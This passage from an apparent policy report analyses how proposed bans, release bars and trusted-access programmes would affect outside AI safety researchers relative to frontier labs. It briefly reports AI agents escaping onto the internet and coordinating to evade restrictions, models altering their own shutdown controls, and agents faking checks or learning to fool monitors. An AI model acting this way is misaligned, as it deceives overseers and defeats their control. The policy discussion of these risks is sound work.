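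Neither list in the article on research mentions alignment. A study of why chatbots flatter their users should be allowed, because it does not advance general abilities. A new way of training models to follow instructions would be a harder case, since a model that follows instructions better is usually more useful for other tasks. A researcher could ask the international body for a ruling. But the draft also forbids funding, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research, so a mistake could get a fellow's mentor and funder into trouble too.

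A treaty aimed at the labs could temporarily widen the gap, depending on which rules governments introduced first. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting the publication and funding of research. During that stage, university groups and nonprofits could be at a disadvantage because they depend on grants and papers, whereas a lab can pay for its own experiments and keep the results to itself.

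Outside researchers would keep their coding agents under the draft as written, because it lets people continue using existing models. The labs would also stop gaining an advantage from early access, because there would be no new frontier models, though they might still have stronger models they had trained but not released.

This permission is based on a judgement that is now out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development. According to the draft, once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control what people do with it as well as how they train its successors. A treaty signed now might therefore have to restrict coding agents directly, and outside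 safety researchers would lose much more than they would have in 2025.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a narrower ban. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that improve themselves recursively, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

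Khanna said he based the bill on conversations with safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI, rather than on what AI executives wanted. Stan mentions no exemption for safety research. Most outside groups would hardly need one, because a student who tells Claude Code to fine-tune a small model isn't running a model that improves itself. The labs are much closer to doing that, so the ban could lower their uplift without changing outsiders'. If it lowered the labs' uplift from 3 to 2, the gap in the simple model would disappear and total safety output would fall by only a fifth.

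The ban might also have very little effect. A lab whose staff approve each step could say that people were still improving the model, even if Claude did nearly all the work. The effect on the gap would depend on how much human involvement the law required.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence broadly, to include a system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. People who violated the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

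The summary mentions no exemption for safety research, and that omission could matter. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Safety researchers sometimes train models to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception. A court would probably not treat a small chatbot trained to deceive as a step towards superintelligence, but few universities would want to be the test case. A commercial lab has more lawyers and could more easily get a ruling in advance.

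Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so outside researchers should be able to keep the agents they already use. Like the MIRI draft, the bill mainly threatens particular experiments and future tools.

State lawmakers have also taken up the idea. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced in December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

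### Pauses that the labs would accept

Anthropic argued in its June essay that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, partly so that alignment research could keep up. It expects it would join a pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it. It thinks a lab that stopped alone would mostly change which lab was ahead.

Alignment research is one of the stated reasons for this pause, so Anthropic presumably wants that work to continue. The essay doesn't say whether researchers could keep using the strongest models for it, and the effect on the gap would depend on that. If the labs stopped training new models but their alignment teams kept access to the best unreleased ones, outsiders would stay as far behind as they were when the pause began.

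Many lab staff support having such an option. In July, more than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government in a signed statement to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison later put the number at 1,324 and listed OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive among the signers. These technical and governance tools would let a restriction bind all the labs at once, but the statement itself does not restrict anyone.

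Such a restriction still looks distant. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their treaty did not exist. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States was winning the race to develop it. The Center for AI Safety thinks a government willing to block a model over hacking could also stop companies from fully automating AI development. So far, though, vendors and officials have limited customers' access, while the bans that would bind the labs remain proposals.

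### Bars on release

A government can also let a lab build a model but forbid the lab to sell it. Several of the bills include similar restrictions. Sanders and Casar would require companies to get final approval before public deployment, and Khanna would require a licence and extensive liability insurance. The bills also limit development, but if Congress weakened them, approval before release might well be the part that survived, since governments already regulate medicines and aircraft in a similar way.

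A bar on release widens the gap without taking anything away from outsiders. Suppose outsiders keep their uplift of 2 while a new internal model raises the labs' uplift from 3 to 4. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, and total safety output grows from 500 to 600. The ladder argument's premise about who loses more is therefore slightly too narrow, because outsiders can also fall behind when only the labs gain.

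How far academic and independent researchers would fall behind depends on how long approval took and how fast the labs were improving. A researcher who wrote about model access in June thought it more likely than not that the labs would not widely release AI that surpasses human AI researchers before they reached superintelligence. If that is right, a legal restriction would partly duplicate what the companies were going to do anyway, and the law would cause less of the gap.

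The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, could widen or narrow the gap. Politico (2026) reported that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to slow or shut down models the department considered too dangerous. The bill would apply to firms with at least $500 million in AI revenue. An order that only stopped a company from serving customers would favour the company's own staff, who could still use the model. If the order switched the model off for everyone, the labs would lose more than outside researchers, because they would have built more of their work around it.

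### Sparing safety research

In principle, a ban could slow work on AI capabilities while letting safety researchers keep their tools. None of these proposals centers on such an exemption. The research article in the MIRI draft comes closest, because it restricts only work that would advance general abilities or make cheating easier to hide.

In the simple model, a perfect exemption leaves both groups of safety researchers where they were, with a ratio of 1.5 and a total output of 500. It prevents the ban from widening the existing gap but does not narrow it.

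An exemption that only the labs could use would be much worse, so who qualifies would matter as much as the ban itself. If in-house safety teams kept an uplift of 3 while outsiders fell to 1, the ratio would be 3, higher than in any row of the table. This could happen unintentionally, for instance if the government approved each lab once but made every university group apply separately.

The labs also have more reason than outside groups to define alignment research too broadly. A method that helps a weak model supervise a stronger one is alignment research, but it may also help a company train the stronger model. An outside group can misuse the label too, but it usually lacks the processors to train a frontier model with the method.

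### Are labs easier to inspect than outsiders?

People who favour a ban can point out that frontier labs are few and large. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could interview a good share of the companies' technical staff, but they couldn't check everyone who might run an open-weight model at home.

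On this view, compliance with a ban would be highest where AI gives the largest advantage, and any evasion would favour outsiders. The table shows the result in the row with a ratio of 0.67.

But AI-assisted research is unusually hard to detect from outside a company. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas using an existing model to design an experiment looks much like using it to answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. Anthropic notes that even training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

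The labs don't always know what is happening on their own machines. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that over 1,000 of its agents had found a way onto the internet in July and were coordinating to get around its restrictions. A government that relies on the labs' reports will miss more than the labs do.

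Most outsiders are easier to monitor than their numbers suggest, because they rent closed models. Every request they make passes through a vendor's servers, where classifiers may already check it. A government could restrict most of them by ordering three companies to do it, and those companies would be enforcing the order within days. Nobody outside the labs checks the labs' own use in the same way. Without inspectors, a ban written to apply equally to everyone could easily become a limit on customers, while the labs kept more than the 1.5 that would restore the old gap.

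To address this, Khanna's bill would place independent auditors in every frontier lab and have them report directly to the new agency. Employees who disabled logging or safeguards could face criminal penalties. Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. An auditor who could read a lab's logs would have a reasonable chance of noticing hundreds of agents running training experiments, but less chance of telling which experiments the law allowed.

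A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would at least help the government measure how much AI-assisted research there is. Introduced by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan in August, it would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work nobody had reviewed. In his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly companies are handing research over to machines. The bill wouldn't restrict anyone, so it wouldn't affect the gap. But if the government couldn't collect these figures, it would have little hope of enforcing a ban.

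On balance, regulators could identify the labs more easily than outside researchers, but would find it harder to monitor their work. A legal ban on AI-assisted research would probably narrow the gap if inspectors worked inside the labs and widen it if they didn't.

### Whether the gap is the right thing to measure

If nobody used AI, in-house and outside researchers would be equal, but the field would produce 200 units of safety research instead of 500. Few outsiders would want equality if it meant that much less research. A narrow gap matters mainly because outsiders need to be able to check the labs' claims about their models. Solving the technical problems depends more on the total amount of research than on the gap.

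Supporters of a ban can reply that it would also give safety researchers more time. Suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in two years. At 500 units a year, safety researchers would complete 1,000 units by then. Under the ban, at 200 units a year, they would need five years to complete the same amount, so the ban would produce extra safety research only if it delayed dangerous AI by more than three years.

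That depends on how much the labs' capability work relies on AI. If the uplift for their capability researchers also fell from 3 to 1, and progress slowed in proportion, the two years would become six. Safety researchers would then finish 1,200 units, a fifth more than without the ban. But progress also depends on processors, which a ban on AI assistance wouldn't take away. In the simple economic model Cotra used, where labour and processors matter equally, cutting labour to a third slows progress only to 58% of its old speed. The two years would then become about three and a half, and safety researchers would complete roughly 690 units.

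That loss depends on the assumption that safety research doesn't need many processors itself. If processors limited it to the same degree, safety researchers would lose less from the ban and end up about a tenth ahead. So a ban on AI assistance alone may help or hurt, depending on which kind of research relies on AI more. A ban that also stopped large training runs, as MIRI proposes, is much more likely to help. Even at 200 units a year, a twenty-year pause would allow 4,000 units.

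Governments could also use the time to write rules and build the means to enforce them, and researchers could study existing models for longer before new ones replaced them. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws asked the labs to agree on a common pace until progress on alignment and safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. By that standard, which compares the two speeds, slower safety research is acceptable as long as capabilities slow down more.

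The calculation also treats a unit of research done with an agent as equal to one done by hand, and there is some support for that. In an experiment described in Anthropic's June essay, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but cost only about $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour. If outsiders could no longer run projects like that, they would lose a kind of research that small groups have never been able to afford with human labour.

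However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Scher and colleagues doubt that automated alignment research will work when it matters most. Early systems may not be able to solve the problems quickly, and more capable ones are riskier to build. Developers would also need to be confident that the more capable systems were already aligned, or that people could get honest work out of them anyway. Someone who shares these doubts will accept a ban that gives up much of today's AI-assisted safety research in exchange for a long delay, but someone who expects agents to do most of the alignment work will think the ban removes the best chance of finishing it.

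## Exemptions and access schemes for safety research

A ban on AI-assisted research would harm alignment work less if safety researchers could keep using the strong models that everyone else lost. AI companies already make exceptions of this kind for other professions through trusted access programmes, which currently cover cybersecurity and biology. The company checks who a user is and what work they do, then gives them a model with fewer restrictions than the public version.

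### Vetted access for security work and biology

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them. The company planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. A request to find a vulnerability in a login page reads the same whether it comes from the site's owner or an attacker, so a classifier that checks only the text has to treat them the same way.

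Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which the company introduced in October 2026:

| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming that a vulnerability is real | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
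| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan can therefore apply for a model that Anthropic doesn't sell to the general public. Applicants must show government ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Approval covers independent bug hunting and work on the applicant's own systems, but work for clients needs a separate application.

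Some safety researchers might get access this way, including those in AI control, where the cybersecurity classifiers have caused trouble. Control researchers own the systems attacked in their experiments, so they could probably show that they had permission. But a scenario that needs a working exploit seems to fall under Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. An organisation's own red team has to document a security programme, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. A small testing firm needs two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. A four-person AI control team with no clients doesn't fit either description well.

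OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Daybreak Trusted Access, but its stated terms offer less to individuals than Anthropic's do. Of its two tiers, Blue and Red, individuals can apply only for Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. Users of the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, get fewer refusals only if their organisation has Red, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval.

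The biology programmes are mostly for institutions. In September, Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. It relaxes only the biology safeguards on Mythos, for professional research. At the time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both the cybersecurity and biology programmes as recently expanded.

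OpenAI attaches more legal conditions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who abuse their access, and a named person in charge of those controls. The organisation must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that broke the terms. A university has staff for these duties, but a nonprofit with six employees might have to give them to one of its researchers.

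OpenAI also has a separate academic plan for small research groups. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that the head of a lab at a US university can apply for free seats to use the company's biology models. The plan excludes the API, so a lab can't send thousands of requests from its own scripts. A safety researcher would find that a severe limit, but the plan shows that a company can design an access scheme for a professor and a few students.

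### Nothing comparable for AI development

In a mid-2026 discussion of model access, one commenter listed the cybersecurity programmes but couldn't recall an equivalent for work blocked by the limits on AI development. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have created one since. When the classifiers on Fable 5 or 5.1 block legitimate security work, Anthropic directs the user to its verification programme, while a researcher whose work on training infrastructure is blocked can press "Send feedback". Anthropic has also been planning a similar verification programme for biology.

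Anthropic offers Mythos to people affected by the cybersecurity and life sciences restrictions, but neither programme's description mentions loosening the limit on AI development, so it isn't clear that Mythos solves the problem for safety researchers.

The omission probably does most outside researchers little harm at present, because Fable's limit covers a narrow set of tasks and few safety groups design chips. Evaluators who measure AI research skills have more reason to complain. The harm would increase sharply if a company or a law restricted ordinary machine-learning code.

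There is a good case for building the programme before a ban begins. The export-control order in June took effect immediately, but Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are overrunning their two-week target because of demand. If several hundred safety researchers all had to apply in the first week of a ban, many would spend a good part of their fellowships waiting for a review.

### Telling safety work from capabilities work

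A cybersecurity programme can rely on the system owner's agreement to a test, which somebody outside the applicant's team can confirm. AI safety research has no equivalent owner, and nobody can certify that an experiment on a language model will make models safer without also making them more capable, because that depends partly on what other people do with the result.

Interpretability is the easiest kind of research to exempt. Suppose a student wants to know where a small model stores the capitals of countries. The student asks a coding agent to record the model's internal states while it answers questions, then to switch off parts of the model and see which answers change. This experiment does not train the model. It could still help a developer, for instance by revealing parts that can be removed to make the model cheaper to run, but most interpretability projects are not close to any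 such use. Exempting the whole topic would therefore allow little that should worry a regulator.

Safety pretraining is a harder case. Researchers change the pretraining data so that a model never learns about some dangerous subject, or so that it sees many examples of an AI behaving well. This requires the same pipeline as training any other model from scratch. An agent asked to write that pipeline can't tell its purpose from the code, and a start-up could describe ordinary data cleaning as safety research.

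A limit on scale works better for this case. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly an eightieth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring. Training one with seven billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²², twice that level. The small run can show that a method has an effect, but researchers may need the large one to learn whether the method still works in a model that people might use. A scale limit should therefore send such projects to a reviewer instead of forbidding them.

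The most difficult case is research that trains models to oversee other models. Suppose a group trains a model to catch coding agents that report checks they never did, like the "blind" reviews the MATS fellow described. Used as a monitor, the model would protect researchers from worthless results. A company could also use it, with no change to the group's code, to score the next agent during training. That agent might then learn to do the checks properly, which would make it a better product, or to fake them more convincingly.

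A reviewer could ask for the model's scores on general benchmarks before and after training, and look more closely if it had improved at unrelated tasks. This would catch some capabilities research presented as safety research. But it wouldn't resolve the oversight case, where the gain appears later, in someone else's model.

An exemption based on scale would therefore be more reliable than one based on topic. It also suits the risk. A single answer about a pathogen could help one person do terrible harm, whereas a student with eight rented processors can't train a frontier model whatever the agent writes, so mistakenly approving that student would do fairly little harm. The main objection is that a better training method discovered on eight processors may also work on 80,000, and a company can read about it in the student's paper. People who, like MIRI, think new methods are the chief danger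 would want someone to review the idea as well as the size of the experiment.

### Who would decide

A lab could run an access scheme most easily because it controls the safeguards and already checks identities, but it also has the clearest conflict of interest. Some applicants would want to publish unflattering findings about its models, and others might be developing methods that would help a competitor. The lab could reject either group by saying their work wasn't safety research, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

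A government has no product to protect, but it has national interests. The US government already helps review every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access, and it was a partner in the biology programme that began with American organisations. Its treatment of the UK AI Security Institute in September suggests how it might treat foreign researchers. The institute had usually tested new models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to hold back their latest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The companies launched those models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September.

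A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. From the outside, earlier practice looked different. OpenAI had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to both the American and British institutes to test its hacking abilities and safeguards. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, also in September, and this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to a news item listed with IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

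The White House request reportedly concerned who tested first, so it may have delayed the institute's access to the models only briefly. But a test after release can't influence the decision to release. If a close ally's official testing body can lose its place in the testing order, a doctoral student in London or Toronto shouldn't count on equal treatment under an American licensing scheme.

Funders know more about the research than a government office does. MATS chooses its fellows, follows their projects and manages their accounts with model suppliers, so it could vouch for them without much extra work. A university could do the same for its doctoral students. A funder's judgement also doesn't depend on whether a paper embarrasses Anthropic. However, a few donors pay for much of the field, and a researcher whose ideas they disliked would then lose both the grant and access to the best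 models.

Splitting the job of vetting researchers would avoid the worst of these problems. The lab could set the security rules and refuse anyone who failed them, while universities and funders decided whose research qualified. The 2024 safe harbour proposal gave outside bodies a similar role. Somebody would still have to hear appeals, preferably a panel that included people from outside the lab's home country.

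### Borrowing from access for evaluators

Companies have done more to let outsiders study their models than to let outsiders use the models in their own research. The terms for studying the models are a useful guide to what safety researchers could ask for in an access scheme.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give the teams that evaluate their models adequate access, including to the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". This includes a helpful-only model, if one exists. The words "as appropriate" give companies some discretion, and they may consider the risk of model theft. The clause applies only to evaluations under the code, so it wouldn't help a student who wanted to use the same model to write training software.

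METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, which shows that such access is practical, and disclosed the arrangement publicly. A METR researcher said the group always states in its reports which version it tested. If a lab refused access that METR needed, the researcher expected METR to complain to the lab and usually to mention the refusal in its report. Such disclosure lets readers consider an evaluator's access when judging its results.

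Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage while only the lab's staff are using it. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound.

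In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four groups.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff work on site with a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI employees. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and some of OpenAI's private alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff members and pays for the computing, but Transluce takes no fee.

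Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. So if an unreleased model turned out to be much more deceptive than the public ones, the committee would learn of it but other safety researchers would not.

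Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling them or their successors. Apollo planned to look at training, evaluations and use within the company, and at whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

Critics soon pointed out that this access fell far short of an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An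 employee worried about a model might well keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily. He thought well of the groups OpenAI chose, but judged that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

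The disagreement sharpened in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

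It is hard to tell from these short accounts which side is right about the agreed scope. But the public heard about the dispute within weeks because Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has also promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A scheme for safety researchers could easily copy both terms. If every applicant could publish a refusal, people would soon be able to see when a lab was turning away its critics.

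### What access demands in return

Security rules are an obstacle mainly in the higher tiers. For Defense Access, an organisation currently needs multi-factor login and must replace its API keys every seven days. From 15 December, it will need phishing-resistant login and will have to stop using long-lived keys. A small nonprofit can manage that, though someone will have to change the scripts that run its experiments. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. These requirements are harder for fellowship programmes to meet, because many fellows use their own laptops and stay for twelve weeks, and the background checks might take nearly that long.

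Small groups could share the burden if one organisation ran a secure workspace for several of them. Anthropic's present terms make this difficult, because approval doesn't transfer between organisations and the company can expel a member that serves outsiders without permission. MATS might be able to treat fellows as its own users, but a cohort of 120 would exceed the 75 places in the Red Team tier. To help safety researchers, a supplier would have to let a host sponsor other groups, which it could do without weakening any of the technical controls.

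Preparing for access requirements is risky too, because they are hard to predict. In mid-2026, one outside team wondered whether to obtain a formal security certificate so that labs would trust it with closed models. A researcher who had been arguing for equal access advised against guessing what labs would require. Before Mythos, he would have expected security to be the main barrier, but Anthropic chose the first recipients for their importance to critical infrastructure, and soon afterwards the barrier was nationality. This unpredictability is a good reason not to spend a year's budget on certification. The login rules for Defense Access are already published and cheap to meet, so a group that does security work loses little by meeting them now.

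Embedded evaluation requires far more resources. Apollo is committing two person-years to its pilot, and Transluce accepts no payment, so its donors have to pay for its staff. Only an established group can spare that many people, and OpenAI would be unlikely to invite an unknown one. The pilot has four participants, while the 2025 headcount included 68 organisations working on technical safety. Supporters of equal access disagree about how much this matters. If three to five groups do most of the work that needs a frontier model, giving those groups access captures most of the benefit. Otherwise the field loses what the remaining groups would have found, including results from unfashionable projects that a well-known organisation might not have tried.

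A lab could admit more people than this. One safety researcher suggested that a lab could keep its actual risk almost unchanged while giving access to about one outsider for every five employees who have it. At a lab where 1,500 employees have access, that would mean 300 outsiders, more than half of the roughly 510 technical safety researchers outside the labs.

Even under a generous scheme, researchers would depend on the supplier's goodwill. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI has a broader right in its biology programme. It can suspend a customer whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety, security or its business, and can change the terms by posting a notice. A doctoral student who planned three years of experiments around such access would be taking a considerable risk. A fixed term would reduce that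 risk if the lab had to give written reasons for ending access early and, unless there was evidence of misuse, let the student finish experiments already under way.
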